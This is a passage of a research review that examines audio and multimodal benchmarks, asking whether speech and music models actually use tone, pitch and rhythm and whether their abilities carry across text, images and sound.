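The open models did worse than the cascade on emotion, and only Phi-4-Multimodal did slightly better on sarcasm. Qwen2-Audio did not behave like a cascade. It agreed with its matched cascade less than Ultravox did, and on sarcasm kappa was 0.05, about what two unrelated systems would get. But its sarcasm accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so this difference did not help.

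The best counter-evidence in the table is Gemini's 8-point lead on sarcasm. Gemini may be using the tone of voice, or its language model may be better at spotting sarcasm from the wording than the different one used in the cascade. *CLASH* (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-Omni, on the same collection of clips, comparing versions that preserved the words with versions that preserved the melody and rhythm of the speech. Qwen3-Omni's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random sarcastic clip above a random sincere one, was 0.299 higher on the versions that preserved the words. A model can therefore do fairly well on this sarcasm test from the words alone. Testing Gemini on just the transcripts would have shown how much of its lead came from the sound.

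*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates words from voice more cleanly. In one part of its benchmark, actors speak neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotions, and the model picks the emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 34.9% right and Qwen2.5-Omni 34.0%, against 16.9% for always choosing the most common answer, so both used the voice to some extent. Adding the transcript to the recording raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni to 19.8%. The transcript only repeated the words in the recording, so the neutral text probably made Qwen2.5-Omni rely less on the voice.

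When the words and voice conveyed the same emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8% from the text, 37.6% from the recording and 40.2% from both. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, it scored 15.7%, less than half what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. People disagree about the emotion in short clips, so a perfect score is not a fair target, but a model that understood laughter should beat that baseline.

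The result for laughs and sighs may not extend to other sounds without words. In *MedMosaic*, the medical audio benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 67.0% on questions about coughs and 61.7% on heart sounds, with ten options per question. GPT-4o's audio model got 57.8% on medical speech but only 2.1% on coughs, below the 10% expected from guessing.

### Information that reaches the model and goes unused

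A model might fail to use a speaker's tone because its audio encoder discards that information, or because its language model receives the information but doesn't use it. Billa tried to find out which happens in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio using a method called LEACE. LEACE finds the directions in a model's activations that predict some property and deletes them while the model runs.

When Billa deleted the directions that predict words, in nine layers at once, Ultravox's accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9% to 0.0%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 78.9%. Deleting the directions for pitch and loudness cut accuracy on emotion from 40.8% to 37.7% and on sarcasm from 57.2% to 53.2%. Billa concluded that speech models need an internal text and barely use the voice information they still hold.

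The 0.0% score is weaker evidence for the first half of that conclusion than it appears. A model that had lost only the words would still guess the right news topic a quarter of the time. At 0.0%, the model was no longer producing usable answers, so the deletion probably damaged more than its knowledge of the words. For Qwen2-Audio, deleting pitch and loudness cut emotion accuracy from 43.5% to 25.5%, which Billa took as evidence that the model partly uses the sound. But deleting random directions cut accuracy further, to 19.1%.

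Billa also decoded words directly from Ultravox's last layer and gave them to a separate copy of its language model. On news topics, which a few keywords are enough to identify, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (κ = 0.94), although only a third of the decoded words appeared in the real transcript. Agreement was much lower (κ = 0.14) when classifying sentences as positive or negative, where a single missing "not" can reverse the meaning.

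Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, give better evidence that the information reaches the language model. They used recordings with the same or nearly the same words but different delivery, such as a question and a statement, or a happy and a sad reading. They compared a model's accuracy in three conditions: with the transcript, with the transcript plus a written note on how the speaker sounded, and with the recording. The share of the possible gain that the recording delivers is

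recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

If a model scores 40% from the transcript, 90% with the note and 60% from the recording, recovery is 20/50, or 40%.

Peng and Nuchged tested four models in eleven combinations of model and task. In eight of these, they could read the correct category from the model's late layers. In seven of the eleven, the model's answers relied less on the recording than on the written note. Phi-4-Multimodal, however, lost the emotion in its audio encoder. When Peng and Nuchged edited the activations in the direction of a category, the answers shifted towards it. This shows that the signal can influence the answer, but the edit is not a repair, because it pushed the model towards one category whether or not that category was correct.

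Written text can override the content of speech as well as its tone. For *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), Billa built 57,602 cases in eight languages in which a written text contradicted a recording, and told the models to trust the recording. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the text 16.6% of the time. When Billa replaced the recording with its transcript, so that two texts conflicted, it followed the wrong one only 1.6% of the time. For GPT-4o the figures were 23.2% and 0.9%. Describing the misleading text as deliberately corrupted reduced the effect by 80%, so the models could often use the speech when the prompt warned them about the text. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) also reduced the effect, by feeding late-layer audio activations back into earlier layers. This raised accuracy on the audio in such conflicts from 0.35 to 0.46, where 0.50 would mean an even balance between audio and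 text.

### Noise

Billa found that speech models did worse in noise than systems working from a transcript. In principle they could do better, because a transcript commits to one version of what someone said, while a speech model could keep other possibilities open. The test mixed a babble of other voices into the recordings, and at the worst level, 0 decibels, these voices were as loud as the speaker.

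Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 90.4% on positive and negative sentences in clean audio, 2.0 points ahead of the cascade. At 0 decibels it scored 80.2%, 5.6 points behind the cascade, which lost only 2.6 points. Across the tasks that can be answered from a transcript, the cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on the sentence and common-sense tests.

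A team that chose between the two systems by their scores on clean audio would pick the wrong one for a noisy street. Whisper's large and varied training data probably explains the cascade's advantage, so it may reflect that recogniser more than cascades in general. The noise tests used only two synthetic voices, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old.

### ESCUCHA and the human comparison

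These experiments rely heavily on short clips and synthetic or acted speech. *ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on 162.9 hours of Spanish YouTube recordings, which last from a few seconds to 85 minutes. Linguists and engineers wrote 1,000 questions about them. One is whether a woman with ALS, a disease that impairs speech, has outlived the life expectancy she mentions. Others are about emotion, accent or who is speaking.

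| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A trained linguist | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni, 30 billion parameters | 74.4% |
| Cascade (Whisper and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3) | 60.0% |
| Five other audio models | 49.2% to 52.8% |
| The same Qwen3 model without transcripts | 41.0% |
| Two Gemma 4 models without audio | 23.8% and 19.5% |
| Random guessing | 23.1% |

The cascade beat every audio model except Qwen3-Omni. One of the models it beat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was not tested on the longest recordings because of a size limit. The small Qwen3 model scored well above chance even without a transcript. The two Gemma models scored near chance, partly because they refused to answer 53% and 32% of the questions and refusals count as errors.

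López, Ayala and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Omni's lead over the cascade shows where reasoning about sound still matters. The comparison cannot establish this because Qwen3-Omni is much larger than the text model in the cascade. A larger text model might have closed some of the 14-point gap by reasoning better about the same transcripts. A fair test would give Whisper's transcripts to the text model on which Qwen3-Omni is built.

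The gap of almost 16 points between Qwen3-Omni and the linguist is easier to interpret as room for improvement, although one trained listener probably does better than most people. Results were most uneven on the questions about speakers who had ALS or had had a stroke. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 36.7% on those questions and 56.1% on the other multiple-choice ones. The cascade scored 63.9% and 58.0%, so Whisper seems to have transcribed impaired speech well. The small text model scored 46.2% on the impaired-speech questions without any recordings, which is higher than Gemini's score with them.

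### Newer models

Two benchmarks from September 2026 include much more recent models. *SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Southeast Asian speech, including recordings of real speakers saying Indonesian sentences with two grammatical readings. Only pauses and stress can separate the readings, so a model that uses only the words should get at most about half of these questions right. On the multiple-choice version, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.5% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 60.7%, while GPT-Audio 1.5 scored 38.9%. The two Gemini models must therefore be using how the sentences are spoken, though far from reliably.

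*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests whether voice agents act on what they hear beyond the words. Each of the 183 scenarios in its VoxParity benchmark keeps the caller's words fixed but changes the sound, which changes the correct action. If a caller agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background, the agent should put the disconnection on hold. If a caller placing a bet sounds like a child, the agent should check the caller's age.

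Mangla measured a system's use of sound as

gain = (score with audio − score with exact transcript) − the same difference for a cascade

The first bracket compares the same model's scores with audio and with a transcript, so there is no need to find a matching language model, even when the model is closed. Subtracting the cascade's difference removes changes caused only by speech recognition errors. If a system scores 0.50 with audio and 0.32 from the transcript, and the cascade scores 0.34 and 0.33, the gain is (0.50 − 0.32) − (0.34 − 0.33) = 0.17.

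Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 had a gain clearly above zero. Across all 28 systems in the study, the median score with audio was 0.34 when the sound mattered, the same as the cascade's. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 0.57. It got both versions of a scenario right 35% of the time, compared with 5% for the cascade. This is good evidence that the model uses the sound, because a system given the same transcript for both versions cannot get both right.

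The leading systems recognised most of the cues but often did not act on them. All four, including Qwen3.8-Omni, identified the medical monitor when Mangla asked what was audible, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway. Mangla estimates that perfect recognition would add 0.04 to their scores, while perfect decisions would add 0.28. On emotional calls, the leading systems gained 0.33 over the cascade when the scenario included a written rule for responding to the emotion, and nothing when it did not.

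People could reasonably disagree about some of those misses without a rule, for example about whether an agent should refuse a payment that a sobbing caller has just offered. About 20 volunteers played the same scenarios as a game, also without the rules but knowing that the voice mattered, and scored 0.61.

Speech models benefit more from a written description of the speaker's tone than from the audio itself. A text-only model that received the exact words and a description of the voice scored 0.76, above every system that used audio unaided. *Hear2Act* (2026) reported a similar result with the older Qwen2.5-Omni. Mangla reports that adding audio to the transcript raised the model's rate of best outcomes only from 14.6% to 15.3%, while writing out the speaker's state as inferred from the audio raised it to 39.6%. Peng and Nuchged's written notes had a similar advantage over recordings, so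 models probably struggle to use a tone they have recognised when choosing an answer.

Mangla's stimuli are mostly synthetic, and nearly all use one Gemini voice. A Gemini model also selected most of the clips for the test, and it agreed with human listeners on only a third of the 61 clips that both judged. This could favour the Gemini systems, but Gemini 3.7 Flash still beat the cascade by 0.30 on recordings that Mangla made in person.

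Models can also use tone crudely. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) changed Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts on sarcasm by altering the acoustic features that the model associates with a sarcastic voice. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026), human listeners relied mainly on loudness and a model mainly on speaking rate, and their ratings were not significantly correlated. A model that beats a cascade on sarcasm may therefore be following a rule of thumb that works for television actors but fails for other speakers.

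### A test that would settle it

Mangla's design is close to what a decisive test needs, because it keeps the words the same while changing the right answer. It would be more convincing with many human speakers recording both versions of each sentence, and with a larger group of listeners answering the same questions. The developer would state in advance any rule that links tone to the answer. Every model would take the test once from the recording, once from an exact transcript, and once from the transcript with a written description of the voice.

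A model that does much better from the recording than from the transcript, and about as well as from the description, is using the tone in the audio. If the description helps and the recording does not, the model can act on the tone when it is described, but either fails to detect it in the audio or detects it and fails to use it in the decision. A probe of the model's activations could help distinguish these two failures. If neither helps, the problem is in the model's judgement, and better audio perception would not change its answers.

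The effect of noise needs to be tested separately on current models. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) has a suitable design. It compares Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade of Whisper and a Qwen2.5 text model of the same size, trains both on the same task data, and adds a third run with perfect transcripts to measure how much recognition errors reduce accuracy. Repeating this comparison at several levels of background noise would show whether the reversal Billa found was a weakness of Gemini 2.0 Flash and its contemporaries or persists in newer speech models.

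## Whether music questions need the music

A speech test can check a model's answer against the speaker's words, but music rarely has such a clear reference. Two people may call the same track "a hopeful folk song" and "quiet guitar with a breathy singer", and both may be right. Weck, Manco and colleagues (2024) point out in *MuChoMusic* that a question about how a film could use a piece of music has many good answers.

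Researchers often score a model's free-form descriptions by the words they share with a human caption, but the ranking of models depends on how those words are counted. *DeepResonance* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared models on MusicCaps, the dataset behind AnyGPT's music scores. MU-LLaMA had trained on the test items, yet NExT-GPT beat it by 16.5 to 9.6 on BLEU-1, which counts shared words. MU-LLaMA won by 16.2 to 14.0 on ROUGE-L, which also considers their order.

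Some musical properties have one right answer, but a test of them can still be easy to pass without listening. *MUB* (Liu and Tao, 2026) collects 500 recordings labeled with tempo, key and time signature. Because 492 of them are in 4/4 time, always answering "4/4" is right 98.4% of the time, while a simple program that analyses the sound got 36.6%.

### MuChoMusic and the models that could not hear

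Weck, Manco and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because they are easy to grade. They took 724 tracks with human-written descriptions from MusicCaps and the Song Describer Dataset, and Gemini 1.0 Pro turned the descriptions into 2,091 questions. The researchers then had 222 people listen to the clips and select every option that seemed correct. They dropped a question if fewer than half of the responses included the intended answer, or if more than half included a wrong option. This left 1,187 questions about 644 tracks.

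Each question has three wrong options. One is relevant but false, one is true of the track but does not answer the question, and one is neither true nor relevant. For "Which instrument initiates the piece?", the options are an acoustic guitar (correct), a synthesizer, vocals and "Rueful tune", which anyone can rule out without listening because it is not an instrument.

Weck, Manco and colleagues tested five audio models on multiple-choice questions about music, where guessing gives 25%. Qwen-Audio did best, at 51.4%. The three models built specially for music scored between 21.1% and 42.9%. MusiLingo scored lowest, partly because it didn't always follow instructions and named one of the options only 71.6% of the time. When they replaced each clip with noise or another track, only Qwen-Audio and SALMONN did significantly worse.

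In *Are You Really Listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to 11 text-only language models. Many declined to answer at first, so the researchers told them to guess. Eight scored above 50%, and the best scored 56.4%. Llama 3 8B beat OpenMU, an audio model built on it. For the audio models, the researchers used published scores, which were higher than their own reproductions, so the comparison if anything favours the audio models.

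The text models did well partly because the wrong options gave clues. One question asks for a track's genre and offers "Acoustic folk", "Techno", "Features acoustic guitars" and "Indie Folk". The third option is not a genre, but it is true of the track and makes techno unlikely. Ten of the 11 models chose the right answer, "Indie Folk". The models also used general knowledge, such as that songs often open with acoustic guitars.

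### Building harder questions

Zang and colleagues kept the recordings, questions and right answers but replaced the wrong options. The text model DeepSeek-V3 wrote many candidates from each track's description, and Qwen 2.5 7B, also a text model, then picked the four it was most likely to choose without the music. A tested model answers each question four times, each time with a different one of these four wrong options left out.

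They measured how much a question depends on hearing with

perceptual index = probability given to the wrong options / probability given to all options

where the probabilities come from Qwen 2.5 7B. If it gives the right answer 40% and the wrong ones 60% between them, the index is 0.6. The average index rose from 0.427 to 0.861, so the right answer's share fell from about 57% to 14%, which is less than an even split would give it.

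On the new questions, the text-only models scored close to chance. The four audio models also did worse than before, though OpenMU now beat Llama 3 8B. The audio models' scores now depended on the recordings, falling to chance or below when noise replaced the music. On the original questions, noise had clearly hurt only two of the four, and neither of those had fallen close to chance.

A text model is prone to picking the new options, and every audio model contains a language model with similar tendencies. A low score could therefore mean that a model perceives little of the audio, or that it relies on those tendencies more than on the audio. Some questions were also faulty from the start. For two of them, the answer key says "Not specified in the description". Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 16.9% of the question-answer pairs as problematic, though some of its objections were wrong.

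Recent models do much better on the harder version, scoring between 40.1 and 72.6 in the Qwen team's comparison. Guessing would be expected to score 25, well below even the lowest of these, so the models very likely use the recordings, unless they trained on the questions, which have been public since 2025.

Questions written by experts still contain clues to their answers. For *HumMusQA* (Weck, Puentes and colleagues, 2026), three music theorists wrote 320 questions and answered each other's without seeing the intended answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash still got 42.7% right from the text alone, and 50.0% on the questions classed as hardest. Asked which country a guitar style was "typical" of, it could pick Brazil because it was the most famous of the four options. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 64.3% with the recordings and 46.2% when noise replaced them, so it kept 54% of its above-chance accuracy without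 the music.

### MUSE

*The MUSE Benchmark* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2025) uses tasks that psychologists use to study hearing. The answer depends on a relation within the sound, such as whether two melodies are the same tune in different keys. The researchers recorded 200 pieces of music for ten tasks of 20 questions each, and tested 200 people as well as models. The table shows the models' accuracy when they answered without written reasoning.

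| Task | Chance | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All listeners | Six expert musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the instrument | 25% | 80.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 89.9% | 98.3% |
| Shape of a melody | 25% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 96.7% | 70.3% | 95.0% |
| Spot a note outside the key | 50% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 100% | 74.2% | 90.0% |
| Same or different rhythm | 50% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
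| Same melody in another key | 50% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 81.4% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Major or minor chord | 50% | 65.0% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 66.8% | 83.3% |
| Same or different chord sequence | 50% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 85.0% |
| Change of key | 50% | 60.0% | 61.7% | 88.3% | 64.6% | 91.7% |
| Which rhythm is more off-beat | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 69.5% | 59.6% | 92.3% |
| Beats in groups of 3, 4 or 5 | 33% | 40.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 43.9% | 73.3% |

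Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average listener on eight tasks. The two open models were near chance on most. Audio Flamingo 3 scored exactly at chance on six, as it would if it gave the same answer every time. Its test was also harder, because it could not handle worked examples or separate clips. The other models received one example per possible answer, so their scores are not zero-shot as the GPT-3 paper used the term.

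On a test of 20 two-option questions, guessing gives between 6 and 14 correct answers about 95% of the time. Gemini's 58.3% on chords and 66.7% on chord sequences are therefore consistent with guessing. Carone and colleagues ran each test three times, but always with the same recordings. The expert scores are even less precise, because only six experts took part and each did half the tasks.

Some correct answers were based on faulty reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the more off-beat rhythm in 37 trials, but when it explained its choice, it counted the off-beat notes correctly in only 4 of those trials.

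### The same music as sound and as notes

Many music questions require both hearing the music and reasoning about it. Researchers can test the reasoning without the hearing by giving a model the notes in written form.

*Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) presents MusICA-MetaBench, a system that generates multiple-choice questions from a user's own music. The user supplies digital scores and, where available, matching recordings and images of the sheet music. A program fills in templates such as "How many times is the note F present in the alto line?", computes the answer from the score, and takes most of the wrong options from the same piece. It doesn't use a language model to write the questions. Each question has five options, so chance is 20%, and models answer it once from the recording, once from the image and once from a text version of the score.

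On questions about 20 synthetic choral pieces, eight systems averaged 28% accuracy with the music, 17% with nothing attached and 20.1% with noise or a nonsense musical score. The 17% is below chance, probably because some models refused to answer when the file was missing.

The drop from 28% shows that the questions need some form of the music, but most of the success came from reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% from the text version, 35% from the image and 31% from the recording. The next two models, both smaller Geminis, scored 23% and 22% from the recordings. With 100 questions per format, guessing gives a score between about 12% and 28%, so only Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher from the recordings than guessing would explain. The researchers tested no human listeners, and people also find it difficult to count the Fs in an inner voice of a choir. Some voice labels came from the score files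 and mean nothing to a listener.

*PianoBench* offers a more natural test with newer models. Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues (2026) took 250 multiple-choice questions from what teachers say in piano lessons on YouTube, about things like chords, accompaniment and style. Each refers to a passage of 2 to 20 seconds. A program transcribed the piano into a list of notes with their pitch, loudness, timing and length. These are some of the scores, with chance at 25%:

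| Model | No music | Recording | Gain from recording | List of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6% | 80.4% | 16.8 | 89.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 52.0% | 63.2% | 11.2 | 57.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48.8% | 55.6% | 6.8 | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0% | 64.0% | 2.0 | 88.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 44.8% | 45.2% | 0.4 | 58.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.8% | – | – | 93.2% |

Adding the recording changed open models' scores by −1.6 to +6.0 points. Bradshaw and colleagues chose wrong options to mislead text models, yet every model scored well above chance without the music. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is too large to be luck, but a 2-point gain on 250 questions could be.

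The list of notes works like the transcript in a speech cascade, and it helped most models much more than the recording did. The comparison slightly favours notes, because the researchers preferred passages that the program had transcribed reliably, but that can hardly explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's 25-point gap. The model evidently has enough musical knowledge to answer most of the questions, but fails to extract the notes from the audio.

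### Instrument and genre

The evidence is strongest for instrument recognition, at least for one familiar instrument playing alone. The MUSE task offered only piano, guitar, bass and drums, so its results are little evidence of whether a model can pick out an oboe in an orchestra or tell which of two guitars is distorted. On questions of the second kind, Qwen2-Audio did little better with the recording than without it.

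Questions about genre and mood had some of the highest scores in HumMusQA, but they may be easier to guess, and Weck, Puentes and colleagues did not report how the noise test affected each category. The test by Manco and colleagues provides better evidence. A model matched clips to ten genres and got 62.0% right, and the list of genres was the same for every clip, so its wording could not give away the answer. However, *CMI-Bench* (2025), which also covers instruments, key and beat tracking, found that models were well behind specialised systems on such standard tasks.

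### Pitch

*PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 28 tasks with mostly synthesised notes, and counted an answer as correct if it was right in any of three notations. Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus named 91.6% of single notes correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro named 14.9%. Averaged over all tasks, Qwen scored 53.9% and Gemini 19.8%. Basic Pitch, a specialised transcription program, scored 75.2%.

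Few musicians can name an isolated note, so Gemini's failure to do so is not a serious flaw. Judging the interval between two notes is a more common musical skill, and on that task Gemini got 19.5% right and Qwen 15.7%, compared with 97.5% for Basic Pitch.

On one set of notes, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 7.1% when it had to name the note and 58.7% when it chose from five options. Guessing explains some of that gain, but probably not all of it, so the model seems to detect roughly how high a note is without being able to name it. A model may therefore do well on a multiple-choice music test with a much rougher sense of pitch than transcription requires.

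Background noise also reduced Qwen's accuracy on the same notes, from 90.5% to 19.0% with crowd noise and to 2.4% with bells. Audio Flamingo Next was most accurate on four-second notes (59.5%) and much less accurate on notes lasting one second (19.0%) or fifteen (28.6%). Its training data included NSynth, a collection of four-second notes, so its better result at that length seems to reflect familiarity with one kind of recording. The evidence suggests that some models can name the pitch of clean, single notes, but it supports little beyond that.

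### Rhythm and harmony

Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell whether two rhythms matched, but it did little better than guessing at how the beats were grouped. In a related experiment, *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone, Ripollés and Roman, 2025) tested whether it could score how off-beat a drum pattern was. Without worked examples, it got 25% right from the recording, where chance is 20%, and 95% right from a list of the drum hits. Two worked examples raised its score from the recording to 63%, so it may be able to get more of the rhythm from audio than the 25% implies, though the experiment used only 20 patterns.

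The evidence that models hear the music is weakest for harmony. In the same experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct type of piano chord from four options 47.7% of the time when given the recording and 97.7% of the time when given the notes. On PitchBench, no model named all the notes in a chord more than 12.0% of the time, while the transcription tool Basic Pitch did so 61.0% of the time. The main counter-example is MUSE, where Gemini scored 88.3% on changes of key. But when it described how far the key had moved, it was exactly right in one of 27 trials, so it may have noticed that something changed without hearing what the change was.

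### Tests that would settle the rest

For genre and mood, researchers could pair each question with two recordings that have different correct answers, as VQA v2 does with pictures. For example, a question could mention a folk song and ask which instrument opens it, with one recording that opens with a guitar and another that opens with a synthesizer. A model that answered "guitar" both times would be relying on what folk songs usually sound like.

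Tests of rhythm and harmony need new recordings in which performers change one thing, such as the single note that turns a major chord into a minor one. Models would answer each question in their own words, once from the recording and once from an exact list of the notes. They would also answer the same questions with other instruments and with background noise. A few dozen trained musicians should take the test too, since six are too few to show what good performance looks like. If a model succeeds with the notes and fails with the recording, as Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly did on PianoBench, its developers need to improve how it processes audio. If it fails with both, it lacks the musical knowledge the question requires.

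## Whether one ability is shared across modalities

A model could do well on pictures, speech and music and still have three separate skills, each connecting one modality to text. For example, it might learn from captioned photographs what a kookaburra looks like, and from labelled recordings that the word "kookaburra" goes with a laughing call, but still fail to pick out the bird's photograph when it hears the call. Zhan and colleagues hoped that text would connect the other modalities in AnyGPT, but all six of its scored tasks convert between text and one other modality, so the scores cannot show whether it did.

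Researchers can test whether an ability is shared by giving a model the same content in different modalities and checking whether it gives the same answer, a property known as cross-modal consistency. They can also write questions that require a picture and a sound together. Both tests are more direct than General-Level, which counts a model's wins over specialist models.

### Six arrangements of the same item

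Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *XModBench*, built 10,220 multiple-choice items whose content exists as text, as a picture or silent video, and as sound. Each item gives a context in one modality and four options in another. One version might play a bark and offer four photographs, and another might show a dog and offer four recordings. Three modalities allow six such arrangements, which makes 61,320 questions. They cover recognising things, position and movement, the order and number of events, language, and general knowledge. Without the context, accuracy was 25.1%, about what guessing would give, so the options alone do not reveal the answer.

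The table shows some of the accuracies. The arrow points from the context to the options.

| | Sound → text | Text → sound | Picture → text | Text → picture | Sound → picture | Picture → sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0% | 64.4% | 88.6% | 79.8% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 62.0% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 59.6% | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 48.6% | 25.7% | 66.8% | 26.5% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
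| People | 92.4% | 91.1% | 95.6% | 91.8% | 91.5% | 86.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, did worst on the two arrangements without text. Wang, Liu and colleagues took such results as a sign that models have trouble aligning sounds with pictures. But the low scores could also come from errors that add up. To match a bark to a photograph, a model has to recognise the sound and also recognise the right picture, and a mistake in either spoils the answer. After a correction for chance, Gemini 2.5 Pro knew 61.3% of the answers from sound to text and 73.1% of those from text to pictures. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the share it should know from sound to picture is

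0.613 × 0.731 = 0.448

and with lucky guesses it should score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.448, or 58.6%. It scored 58.9%. The same calculation for picture to sound gives 58.4%, and it scored 60.8%. The predictions are also within nine points of the real scores in each of the five groups of tasks.

This model, then, seems to link sounds to pictures about as well as its weak sound recognition allows. A model with no such link would have scored 25%. The calculation does not show how the model makes the link. It might find the word for the animal and then match a picture to that word, or it might use an internal representation of the animal that does not depend on words. The calculation also assumes that failures in the two steps are unrelated. If the same items tend to be hard in both steps, the expected score would be above 58.6%, and the calculation would hide some loss in the link itself.

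VideoLLaMA 2 scored well above chance from pictures to text and from sounds to text, but at chance from sounds to pictures. It also scored at chance whenever the answer options were clips, even when the context was written. It probably could not handle four clips at once, in which case its scores do not show whether it had linked sounds with pictures or had separate skills.

### Disparity and direction

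Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how much a model loses when one modality replaces another. For sound in place of text, the measure is

disparity = (picture → sound − picture → text) + (sound → picture − text → picture)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the formula gives (60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8), or about −49. This is the sum of two gaps, so the average loss is about 24 points. The model did worst with sound. Replacing pictures with sound lowered its score by 16 to 17 points on average, and replacing text with pictures lowered it by about 8. The same calculations for people give losses of 5, 2 and 3 points, respectively.

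The measure of direction compares an arrangement with its reverse:

imbalance = accuracy(X → Y) − accuracy(Y → X)

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher from pictures to text than from text to pictures, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 16.7 points higher. (The paper's discussion reverses this direction.) For sound and text, the gap was 6.6 points in both models. A gap like this can arise even if the link works equally well both ways, because the model has to interpret one picture when it is the context but four when they are the options, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. People also scored 3.8 points lower with pictures as options.

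The abstract of *XModBench* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scores less than 60% on spatial and temporal reasoning. The full results give 50.1% for spatial tasks and 60.8% for temporal ones, against 89.7% and 88.9% for people. On spatial tasks, the model scored 88.3% from pictures to text and 75.8% from text to pictures, but between 30.3% and 41.0% in the four arrangements with sound. It could reason about positions that it saw or read about, but could not tell from a recording where a sound came from. Some of these questions depend on differences between the left and right channels, so a system that mixes the channels into one before encoding them could not answer, however well its modalities were linked.

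In some tasks, the text, image and audio versions do not really have the same content. The singer task uses a name, a portrait and a song, and the film task uses a plot summary, a poster and the sound of a trailer. Someone can know a singer's voice without having seen the singer's face. If a model answers differently for the picture and the sound, it may just have a gap in its knowledge.

### The same question as text and as a picture of text

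Text can be turned into an image without changing its content. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build REST, a test that gives a model each question in three forms: as ordinary text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture, with part of the question in the image. The questions come from three existing tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, plus 150 new puzzles with simple equations, which no model could have memorised. Each model also had to copy out the text in the image, and the main results include only questions that the model copied perfectly.

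They scored consistency as

consistency = questions with the same answer in all three forms / all questions

Scores across 15 models ranged from 6.6% for the smallest DeepSeek-VL2 to 90.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Most of the largest gaps favoured text. On the arithmetic questions, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 79.4% right from text and 50.5% from images, although it had transcribed the images without error. Phi-4 solved 85.9% of the same questions in at least one form, but only 36.7% in all three. Having a model transcribe the image before solving the problem helped in some cases and hurt in others.

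The consistency score partly reflects accuracy, because a model that often makes mistakes will also often disagree with itself. On the new equations, GPT-5-mini was right 98.7% of the time from text, 95.3% from the mixture and 97.3% from images. If its errors in the three forms were unrelated, it would be right in all three 0.987 × 0.953 × 0.973 = 91.5% of the time, which is close to its consistency of 91.9%. For the best models, much of the inconsistency on this task could be occasional slips that have little to do with the modality. Gaps in accuracy between forms, like the 29 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are better evidence that the form of the question matters. A comparison with two wordings of the same text would help separate these effects, since López and colleagues found that rewording alone can change a model's answers.

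The look of the image also affected results. REST+, a harder version of the test, presents each question as text and in ten images with different fonts, resolutions and colours. GPT-5-mini's consistency was 67.6% on REST+, against 85.8% for questions from the same source in the three-form test. Some of that drop occurs because it is harder to give the same answer eleven times than three. Most models did better with coloured text than with black.

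Larger versions of two model families were only slightly more consistent. The researchers prompted the commercial models to think step by step but ran them with their reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting, so the results may understate what these models can do when they reason for longer.

van Sprang and colleagues also looked for a cause. They took 1,000 photographs with a label each, fed the open models the photograph and the written label separately, and compared the activations. For each photograph they checked whether the most similar label was the right one. Models that passed this check more often also tended to be more consistent on REST. This fits the idea that inconsistency arises when a model represents pictures and words in different ways, but a generally better model would probably do better on both measures anyway. The researchers leave open whether making the representations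 more alike would make the answers more consistent.

### Where the two answers diverge

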